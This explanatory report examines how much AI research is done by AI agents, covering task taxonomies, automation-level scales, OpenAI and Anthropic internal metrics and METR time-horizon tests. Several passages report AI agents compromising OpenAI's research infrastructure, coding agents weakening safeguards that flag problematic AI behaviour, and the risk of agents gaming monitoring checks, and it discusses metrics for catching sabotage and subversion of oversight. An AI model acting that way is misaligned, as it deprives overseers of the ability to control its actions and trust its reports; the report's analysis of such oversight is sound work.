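# How much of AI research is done by AI agents, how far that share could grow, and what it means for researchers

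## The stages of AI research and the ways of measuring who does them

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better or safer, from choosing a question to training models and reporting the results. Most of it is empirical work in which researchers change something about how a model learns, run the changed version on a cluster of specialised chips, and check whether it outperforms the old one. For most of the field's history, people did every step. *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI systems doing a growing share of the work.

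An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster, with little or no human input between steps. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run crashed. The agent reads the logs, edits the code, starts a new run and reports back. If agents take over enough of AI research, the result is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

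The share of AI research that agents do today is hard to state, because research is a series of quite different activities with no natural unit for adding them up.

### One small project in six phases

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. It is little use here because its entry for computer research scientists opens with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives a finer list of over sixty tasks, grouped into six phases. OpenAI has since adopted the list for its own reporting, and summarises the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

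A small invented project illustrates each stage. A researcher suspects that a language model learns faster if it trains on short texts first and long ones later than if it trains on texts of all lengths in random order.

Someone first has to decide that the hunch is worth testing. Chips are scarce and colleagues need them for their own ideas, so this decision includes setting a computing budget and often dropping other work.

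In the design stage, the researcher turns the hunch into an experiment. She plans to compare two small models with the same size, data and budget that differ only in the order of the texts. Two runs of the same recipe never give exactly the same result, so she plans three runs of each, from different random starting points. She also decides in advance that the new order will count as a success only if it reaches the old order's accuracy with at least 5% less computing.

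The next stage, often the longest, is building the code and datasets. The researcher needs a program that sorts texts by length and feeds them to the model, a script to launch six runs, and a set of test questions that don't appear in the training data.

Epoch AI splits the running phase into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping models already in use available to their users. The last hardly matters for a small experiment, but the other two do. If a chip fails on the second night and one run's error rate jumps, somebody must notice and decide whether to restart from a saved copy or wait for the run to recover.

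In the analysis, the short-first models appear to need 7% less computing. But the three runs of the old recipe differ from one another by nearly as much, and the researcher finds that the sorting program silently discarded the longest texts, so the two groups of models were trained on different data. The researcher fixes the bug and goes back to building. Once there is a fair result, the researcher communicates it in a memo to the team that trains the company's main model. That team must then decide whether to adopt the change, and the cycle starts again.

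Other papers divide the work into different stages, which affects the share attributed to agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. These roughly follow *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). The researchers Owen interviewed thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The four-stage list counts writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, so an agent that only writes code would have a large share of design by this list and none by the other.

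Epoch AI presents its list as a first attempt. Its rule was to split a task whenever the parts might be automated at very different times, which is sensible but requires guessing in advance when each part will be automated. The list also describes how people work. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and they could make progress in ways that look nothing like the present workflow.

### A scale for the agents' part in a task

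Epoch AI also rated each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, credits Epoch AI and adds the labels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The right-hand column below applies each level to the text-sorting program from the example.

| Level | What it means | The sorting program |
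|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes it alone |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally handy, but the work goes on as before | The researcher looks up a forgotten command |
| AL2 | AI assists: it speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI suggests lines of code, and the researcher checks each |
| AL3 | AI collaborates: it does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the sorter and the data loader, and the researcher fits them together |
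| AL4 | AI leads: it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks for short-to-long training and approves the finished code |
| AL5 | AI is autonomous, with little or no human involvement | An agent decides that it needs the program, writes it and uses it |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for the division of labour, because that is where the person stops assembling the work and starts supervising it. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the work, so an agent that produced the faulty sorter without help was still working at AL4 or above. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Each rating also applies to a single task, so the percentage of all work at AL4 depends on whether each task counts once or in proportion to its hours.

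Another scale, from *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation across the sciences, emphasizes checking. Its five levels, L0 to L4, are based on who controls the workflow, who executes it and who validates the result. A system that runs a whole project from idea to manuscript is only L2 if people must judge whether the result is valid and new. L3 requires credible results without routine human verification at each step, and the survey treats no current system as a mature example. The same agent could therefore sit near the top of Epoch AI's scale and in the middle of this one.

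### What the companies mean to hand over

OpenAI has been the most explicit about its targets. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines a "research intern" as an AI system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. The company had reached that goal by its own measurements. Its next target, due by March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher" that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning (the technique behind current AI models) and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), "enabling iterative improvements".

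The first definition covers only "well-defined" tasks, so somebody must already have done the deciding and most of the designing. In the example above, that person also had to think of the 5% standard. The word "can" leaves open how often the system succeeds. The second definition is looser. It keeps the supervisor but doesn't require a well-defined task or specify what supervision involves. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines a grander version, "a whole research lab in a data center".

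OpenAI says that, for now, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. On Epoch AI's scale, the intern looks roughly like AL3 or AL4 for building, running and parts of analysis. The automated researcher would extend AL4 to design and perhaps to some deciding. Neither definition reaches AL5, because both keep a person in charge.

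Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover into three functions: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decisions include both setting a direction and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run. The description "people set the goal and check the result" leaves out authorisation. A company could require people to authorise every such step while agents chose all the experiments.

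### Why the share has no single value

Without agents, the invented project would take 100 hours of human work: 10 deciding, 15 designing, 40 building, 15 running, 15 analysing and 5 communicating. If agents did all of the building and running and half of the analysis, they would replace 62.5 of those hours (40 + 15 + 7.5), and people would still work 37.5.

Other ways of counting give different results. Two of the figures below also require assuming that the agents run for 200 hours in total, with several running at once, and that the researcher gives them 20 separate tasks and has to step in on 5.

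| Measure | Value for the same project |
|---|---|
| Code written by agents | Nearly 100% |
| Tokens produced by AI | Nearly all |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 5.3 |
| Delegated tasks completed unaided | 75% |
| Human hours replaced | 62.5% |
| Projects led by agents | 0 of 1 |

All six are correct, so a company could quote the first to sound advanced or the last to sound careful.

Code is the easiest output to count, because software teams already log who changed which line. But counting it leaves out all other work, and a long, clumsy program scores higher than a short, good one. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such measures are already saturated or soon will be, because once agents write over 90% of a company's code, as they do at Anthropic, even a large change in how research is done can barely raise that share.

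Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write. Their one advantage as a measure is that a classifier can sort them by phase. OpenAI did this with Epoch AI's list and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This is weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because dropping a project takes one sentence, while reading the logs of a failed run can take a million tokens. Human thought leaves no tokens, so token counts can show how agents divide their effort but not how much of the work is done by agents and how much by people.

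An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. In the example, 200 hours make 25 agent-workdays, against 4.7 human workdays, which gives a ratio of 5.3. If agents then get stuck and repeat themselves for another 200 hours, the ratio doubles to 10.7 and the project is no further along. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is likewise a sum of running time, though Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like extra researchers on the staff. A case in mathematics cited by Pistillo and colleagues shows how much running time can differ from a count of people. To resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to 110,000 agent-workdays for one result.

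Unlike the previous measures, the share of tasks that agents complete unaided takes success into account. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported that this share was 46% at OpenAI for research tasks of two to four hours. It covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, leaving out those they kept because they expected an agent to fail. If researchers start delegating harder tasks, the share can fall even as agents improve. Interventions also vary, from a one-line hint to a rescue. The share also depends on how success is judged. OpenAI used an AI classifier and excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

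Human hours replaced comes closest to what most people mean by a share of the work. It is also the only one of the six measures that nobody can observe directly, because it requires estimating how long people would have taken. The estimate should subtract the time people spend on the agents. If the researcher spends 10 hours writing instructions and checking results, the saving falls from 62.5 hours to 52.5.

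A harder problem is that having agents changes what work people choose to do. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this as an objection to the whole idea of a "fraction of work done by AIs". Suppose the researcher, because agents are available, tests nine more orderings of the texts, each of which would have taken 20 hours to build and run by hand. The project now contains 280 hours of work at human speed, of which agents do 242.5, or 87%. The calculated agent share has risen, but the researcher still works the same 37.5 hours, and nobody would have done the extra 180 hours of work by hand.

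The number of projects led is the strictest measure. It stays at zero through enormous changes in daily work, then jumps when agents take over the remaining phases. But it shows differences that averages hide. Two laboratories could both report that half of all human hours have been replaced, even if agents do half of every project in one, while in the other they do all of every second project and people do the rest unaided. Pistillo and colleagues worry about the second pattern because it contains lines of research with no person in them. They want companies to report automation levels for each task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

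None of the six gives the speed-up, which depends on how long the project waits for its slowest remaining step.

### The metrics of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, accept that no single measure is enough and propose fourteen to use together. Ten relate to how far automation has gone. The other four concern oversight: tests of whether a company would catch an AI system sabotaging its research, tests for misaligned behaviour, the rate of defects in AI-produced work, and a count of real attempts by AI systems to subvert oversight.

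Three of the ten measures come from experiments. The simplest is agents' scores on research-like tasks, which indicate what agents could do if a company let them. Existing tests focus heavily on software engineering, and their goals are clearer than those of real projects. A second, more expensive measure compares people alone, agents alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something, though what they contribute depends on the rules for working together. The third measure is the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It measures progress itself, but the cause could be cleverer agents, better data or larger training runs.

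Surveys supply two more measures. The first asks staff how much time AI saves them on each kind of task, or how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Their answers can shift as they get used to their tools and raise their expectations, and they may leave out tasks that agents have fully taken over because they no longer think of them as part of the job. The second asks about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing up computing power or releasing a model, and whether AI drafted the options and people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. This is the most useful measure on the list for the deciding phase, which counts of code and tokens barely capture. It is also among the most sensitive for a company to disclose, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

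The remaining five come from company records. Time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code to directing and reviewing agents, although it can't see someone thinking on a walk. A list of permissions would record which actions agents may take without approval; the practice may be laxer than the list. Headcount ought to fall as agents replace people, yet it could rise for as long as people remain the scarce ingredient. The distribution of computing power would show how much goes to agents working inside the company. Finally there is the capital share of research spending:

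capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

A team that spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If agents replace staff, the share goes up. It also goes up if the company pays for one very large training run, or if chips become more expensive.

Companies have begun to publish some of this, each with its own definitions. *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a second OpenAI post, sorts its figures into inputs, process and outputs. It counts lines of code changed as an output, which is reasonable for a software team, but the output of the example project was an answer about the order of texts. Chan and colleagues point out that differing definitions could make comparisons between companies misleading and that outsiders may be unable to check the figures. A company that fears government intervention also has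 a motive to understate its automation.

They also warn that agents could do nearly all the tasks in AI research while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, limited the pace of everything else. Any measure of share would then show high automation without faster progress, and automating that last activity could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measured share. In the 100-hour project, handing all of the deciding to agents would raise the share of hours replaced by ten percentage points, less than the increase when agents took over the running.

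## What AI companies' own records show

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how much of their research work they give to agents. OpenAI's two posts, on September 6 and November 18, mostly measure activity (running time, spending, tokens and finished tasks). Anthropic rated its work by automation level in a September 17 release and has separately reported how much of its code Claude writes. Almost all of these figures rose steeply during the year, but some could have risen substantially even if agents had taken over little more of the research.

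### Running time and spending at OpenAI

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, a ratio OpenAI published in September. By the time of OpenAI's November post, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news summary of that post.

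These numbers are less dramatic when converted to hours, because an agent can run all night. At eight hours per workday, 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours, or about one agent per person running around the clock. The later figure is 45.6 hours, or about two agents per person.

In practice, the agents' running times overlap. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. OpenAI's September count of these peaks included subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle parts of a task, so a researcher could reach four with a single instruction.

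OpenAI also valued its researchers' use of agents in dollars, at the list prices outside customers pay for access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October values below and their growth since September, from which the September row is calculated.

| Daily agent use at list prices | Median researcher | 90th-percentile researcher |
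|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The researcher at the organisation's 90th percentile uses agents about ten times as much as the median researcher, so an average such as 5.7 agent-workdays may describe heavy users better than typical ones. The dollar values are based on list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models, so they aren't bills, despite the headline on Udinmwen's article. A day of agent use valued at $2,400 therefore doesn't show that the work was worth that much to anyone.

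Median spending roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, while average running time less than doubled. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests that a typical hour of agent time became much more expensive. OpenAI says the rise in spending could reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, or changes in how the models behave and in the software around them. If a researcher gives the same job to a more expensive model, spending rises even though the researcher has delegated no more work.

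The timing of the rise is also odd. In the September post's chart, median spending stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 in June, stays roughly flat into July and then climbs to about $600 by late August. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wondered what caused the sudden climb. It began around the time OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions, and teams had to rework their workflows. Some of the extra agent use in August may therefore have been repair work, though this is a guess based on the dates.

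In these posts, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median for people who design experiments may therefore be higher or lower. The September figures cover most but not all agent use, because researchers' tools change faster than the company's tracking.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In OpenAI's token counts, the largest category of delegated work in January was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but planning was still minimal.

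As AI agents gave more technical help, OpenAI researchers appear to have asked their colleagues for less. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people.

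This is some of the best evidence in either post, even though it covers a small part of the work. When a researcher no longer asks a colleague for help, the colleague gets that time back, whereas an agent can produce many tokens without saving anyone time. OpenAI's staff credit the agents, which they say excel at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. But some people may now put up with problems they would once have reported, or better infrastructure may be causing fewer problems.

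The evidence on experiments is weaker. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose over the same period. But the company's computing power also grew a lot, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without Codex. The measure also counts a ten-minute test the same as a week-long training run.

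### How often agents finish a task alone

OpenAI's success rates come from an AI classifier, itself an agent, that judged the tasks. OpenAI grouped these tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. According to the September post, success rates rose between January and July in several of these groups.

But agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, a person had to correct or redirect the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

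The November post dealt with this by reporting how often agents succeeded without any intervention. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents working alone therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

That is fast progress for seven months. But the agent still failed or needed help on 65% of the longer tasks in October, which would matter to a manager planning a week's work around such a system. That result is compatible with OpenAI's announcement a month earlier that it had reached its "research intern" goal, because the goal sets no success rate.

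The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded alone on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) and serving (making those answers available to users).

The gap may exist because monitoring a training run mostly means spotting known kinds of trouble in a stream of numbers, whereas serving code has to be fast as well as correct and fit into a large system that other people are also changing. An agent may also be able to score well on monitoring without doing it well. If the run is healthy in 75 of 100 checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run is right 75 times. Whether this inflates the 79% depends on how the classifier treats uneventful checks.

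The 25% at the other end counts only the tasks that agents completed without help. According to the summary of Udinmwen's article, agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but that 75% includes tasks on which the agent succeeded after some help. If interventions are as common there as they were among the longer tasks in the September post, the agent and the researcher together succeed more than twice as often as the agent does alone. The joint rate matters more to somebody who wants the code, while the unaided rate matters to somebody who wants to know whether the researcher could do something else in the meantime.

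### What OpenAI's staff think

The November post included a survey of 101 people on what they would give up to keep the most capable coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

These answers give a rough estimate of how much the agents raise productivity. A team of ten that would give up four people thinks six people with agents get about as much done as ten without. If output rises in proportion to headcount, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10 ÷ 6). The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7).

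Both figures are far below what 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher might suggest. They are imprecise, because the trade was hypothetical and a team could put off the missing colleagues' work for three months. Some respondents may also have imagined still having weaker agents rather than none, in which case the agents' full value would be higher than these figures. Still, the people who use the agents every day seem to value them as a large improvement to their team, not as a replacement for most of it.

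In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement, the skill of choosing questions and knowing what evidence would settle them. They also complained about "AI slop", output that looks finished but is of poor quality. Slop is a particular nuisance in research because a wrong comparison behind a plausible chart is harder to notice than a program crash, and may shape the next month's experiments.

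The interviewees credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's flagship models. They said Codex had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

The remark about pretraining is an anecdote, and "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing the idea to running the test that suggested it. But the remark concerns deciding and designing, which token counts barely measure. If agents take over more of that work, reports like this may show it before token counts do.

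OpenAI also tallied, in workweeks, where its researchers put their effort. The tally for safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI links the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It treats the tally as a proxy for where effort went, not a full count of hours.

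So the increase isn't evidence that agents freed people to work on safety. Agents may even have created part of the extra work. Any estimate of the human hours that agents replace should subtract the hours a company has to spend investigating what its agents did and building stronger barriers around them.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic has been more explicit than OpenAI about the share of work done by agents. Its simplest figure is for code. The company reported that more than 80% of the code going into its production codebase came from Claude, according to the AI news site The Decoder. That share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

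In the same account, Anthropic's leadership estimated a total share above 90%, but this included scripts and experimental code. By November 2026, the company put the share above 90% for merged code alone, in a statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase, so the two figures measure different things and the later claim is stronger.

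Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This increase makes Claude's share of the code harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer shipped 100 lines a day in 2024 and now ships 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, the engineer still writes 160, more than in 2024. Even if Claude writes 90%, the engineer writes 80, only a fifth less than in 2024. In principle, then, Claude's share could reach 80% or 90% with little reduction in the amount of code people write.

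Anthropic's staff don't all work like that. One employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. So AI is replacing some human coding as well as producing a great deal of extra code, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much of each is happening.

People disagree about how much the extra code is worth. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog included a guess that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of very low-value code. One reader found this surprising because the post measured AI's share by what people commit to the company's repositories. The objection has some force, since engineers presumably discard much of the worst code before committing it. But a company can also keep working code that it didn't need. The guess is also over a year old, and agents have improved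 a lot since.

### How Anthropic rates the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out its methods so other companies could take the same measurements.

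Anthropic measured the agent share on Epoch AI's scale. Work that Claude "leads" is at AL4, where people supervise and approve. In Anthropic's example, Claude diagnoses a broken data or software pipeline, repairs and tests it, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Work labeled "AI collaborates" is at AL3.

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. More than 90% of the work was at the "AI collaborates" level (AL3) or above. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves more than 64% at AL3, so a person was still directing the agent closely in most of the company's research work.

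The jump from under 1% to 26% looks enormous partly because it counts only work that reaches AL4. For example, an agent might have been able to write every piece of a program in February but needed a person to join them. If it could join them itself by August, the whole task would move from AL3 to AL4, though the agent would be doing only slightly more. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work up to that level.

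According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by the human working time they take. That is better than giving every task equal weight, because otherwise a task people do for ten minutes a month would count as much as one that fills half their week.

But the result depends on when the hours are measured. In the invented project about the order of training texts, people would have spent 40 of 100 hours on building. Suppose an agent now leads the building, and a person spends 4 hours supervising it. With the original hours as weights, agents lead 40% of the project. If the company measures again after the handover, building takes up only 4 of the remaining 64 hours, and agents lead about 6% of the project. The phrase "human working time" fits both methods. With the new hours as weights, the index would understate how much work people had handed over, because work would count for less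 as soon as agents took it on.

Some of the ratings come from Claude. They cover who did the work rather than how good it was, which makes the method less circular than it sounds, but the line between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement. If Claude underestimates how much a researcher's short corrections contributed, it will place too much work at AL4. A company could check this by having people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

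The 26% is also an average, and agents lead some projects much more than others. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". One such project barely changes a company-wide index, but it is much closer than the average piece of work to the arrangement the companies are aiming for.

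Anthropic has also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it reported elsewhere that Claude sessions are about 80% "idly waiting for human input". If the sessions in the two statements are comparable, perhaps 6,000 of the 30,000 agents were active at a given moment. Any figure for running time also depends on whether idle time is counted. With sessions idle 80% of the time, a company that counted open sessions would report five times as many agent-workdays as one that counted only active work.

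Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of tasks of a certain length that agents finished unaided, among those researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's is the share that agents led of all the research work it measured, including work no one chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a fifth of their work and agents finished 46% of that unaided, agents would have done about 9% of the total alone. An agent can also lead a task in Anthropic's sense but need several corrections, in which case the task would not count as an unaided success in OpenAI's figure.

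### What else could have raised the figures

Both companies chose which measures to publish, and both can use high numbers to support their arguments. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, a business essay arguing that as models improve, more work becomes worth doing and customers can then spend more. Anthropic published its index in support of a slowdown, and a rapid rise strengthens the case for one. This doesn't mean the figures are false, but a measure that barely changed was less likely to appear in a headline.

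Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In September, Anthropic said it planned to let several outside organisations monitor measurements like its own, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Such monitoring would help more with errors in the counting than with the choice of what to count.

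The success rates depend on the classifier, which has to infer what the researcher wanted and whether the agent delivered it, often from a conversation in which the researcher never says. A researcher who gives up and writes the code by hand may leave no complaint in the conversation. If the time estimates are twice as long as they should be, the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group take people only one to two hours, and 46% is a less impressive result.

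In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A classifier that checks only whether an agent completed the request could still count such a session as a success.

OpenAI's September charts exclude uncertain outcomes, which could greatly affect the success rates they show. Suppose that out of 100 sessions the classifier can't judge 40, and that agents succeed alone in 28 of the other 60. The published rate would be 47%, but the true rate would be 28% if all 40 uncertain sessions were failures and 68% if all were successes. The uncertain sessions probably aren't a random sample either. It's much harder to tell whether an analysis drew the right conclusion than whether a crashed run starts again, so a rate that leaves out the unclear cases will tend to describe the parts of research that are easiest to check.

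OpenAI also left out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This sensibly reduces noise, but it removes rare kinds of work, including anything that only a few senior researchers do.

The largest uncertainty about the trend comes from changes in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI itself cautioned. By OpenAI's figures, agents finish 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks without help. Even if those rates never improved, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% if researchers went from delegating only serving code to delegating a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% serving code. That rise is nearly as large as the reported increase on two-to-four-hour tasks.

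The real shift was surely less extreme, and OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated length, which reduces the problem. But monitoring was one of the categories that grew notably between January and August, so the example is plausible. Researchers also get better at writing instructions and at guessing which jobs an agent will finish.

A shift towards harder tasks would push the rate down instead, and OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time. If this effect is the larger of the two, the agents improved more than the published rates indicate. OpenAI could check by giving October's agents a sample of the March tasks with the same instructions, though some tasks would no longer run because the surrounding code has changed.

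## Tests on research tasks with a clear score

A company's success rates shift whenever its researchers change what they delegate. A test avoids this by giving every model the same tasks. In one common design, the organisers set a goal, write a program that scores progress towards it, and limit the time or computing power. An agent can then make a change, check its score and try again for hours or days, without anyone having to read its work between attempts.

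Anthropic runs a small test of this kind on each new model. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and must speed it up as much as it can without failing any test of whether the results are still correct. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. That estimate doesn't show how far the researcher would get in a month.

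RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but when both had 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A 52-fold speed-up and a RE-Bench score have no common unit. To compare such results, METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length, in human time, of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate.

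To estimate it, METR first collects tasks that have a clear standard of success and gets people with relevant expertise to do them. The original collection combined RE-Bench, HCAST (a larger set of mostly software tasks), and 66 short new tasks. The human time for a task is the average time of the successful attempts. If METR has no successful attempt to time, it uses an estimate.

Next, the model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. Models usually do well on tasks that take people a few minutes and badly on tasks that take days, so METR fits a falling curve through the results. One way to write that curve is:

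P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50% whatever b is. For example, if h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. For someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time, the same data would therefore give a horizon of only one hour.

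Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, which gives a doubling time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little over threefold a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

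The 27 hours refer to how long the task would take a person. An agent may finish it much faster, and the figure doesn't mean that the agent can replace a person for 27 hours of ordinary work. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 82% of six-hour tasks. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, according to the company's own classifier.

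The gap has several possible explanations. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a fixed standard of success, whereas a researcher's request may leave out much of what the agent needs to know. OpenAI also does not count an agent as working unaided if it needed one small correction to succeed. The hours may not be comparable either, because METR's testers are often new to the software and need longer than someone who works on it every week.

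### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR's test has few long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version, only 31 of 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those, and the other 26 times were estimates. Paying people to do more long tasks quickly gets expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

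Strong models also complete nearly every task, but METR needs failures to locate the 50% point. If a model completes almost every task of up to 16 hours, its results fit a horizon of 20 hours nearly as well as one of 60. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally.

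In this range, small statistical decisions start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. This makes sense because a penalty that flattens the curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks when most results are successes.

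The November update added longer tasks, which should help. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimated that these tasks would take people far longer than the originals, so the new horizons may still depend on guesses about how long people would need.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter by rerunning METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. Including their uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

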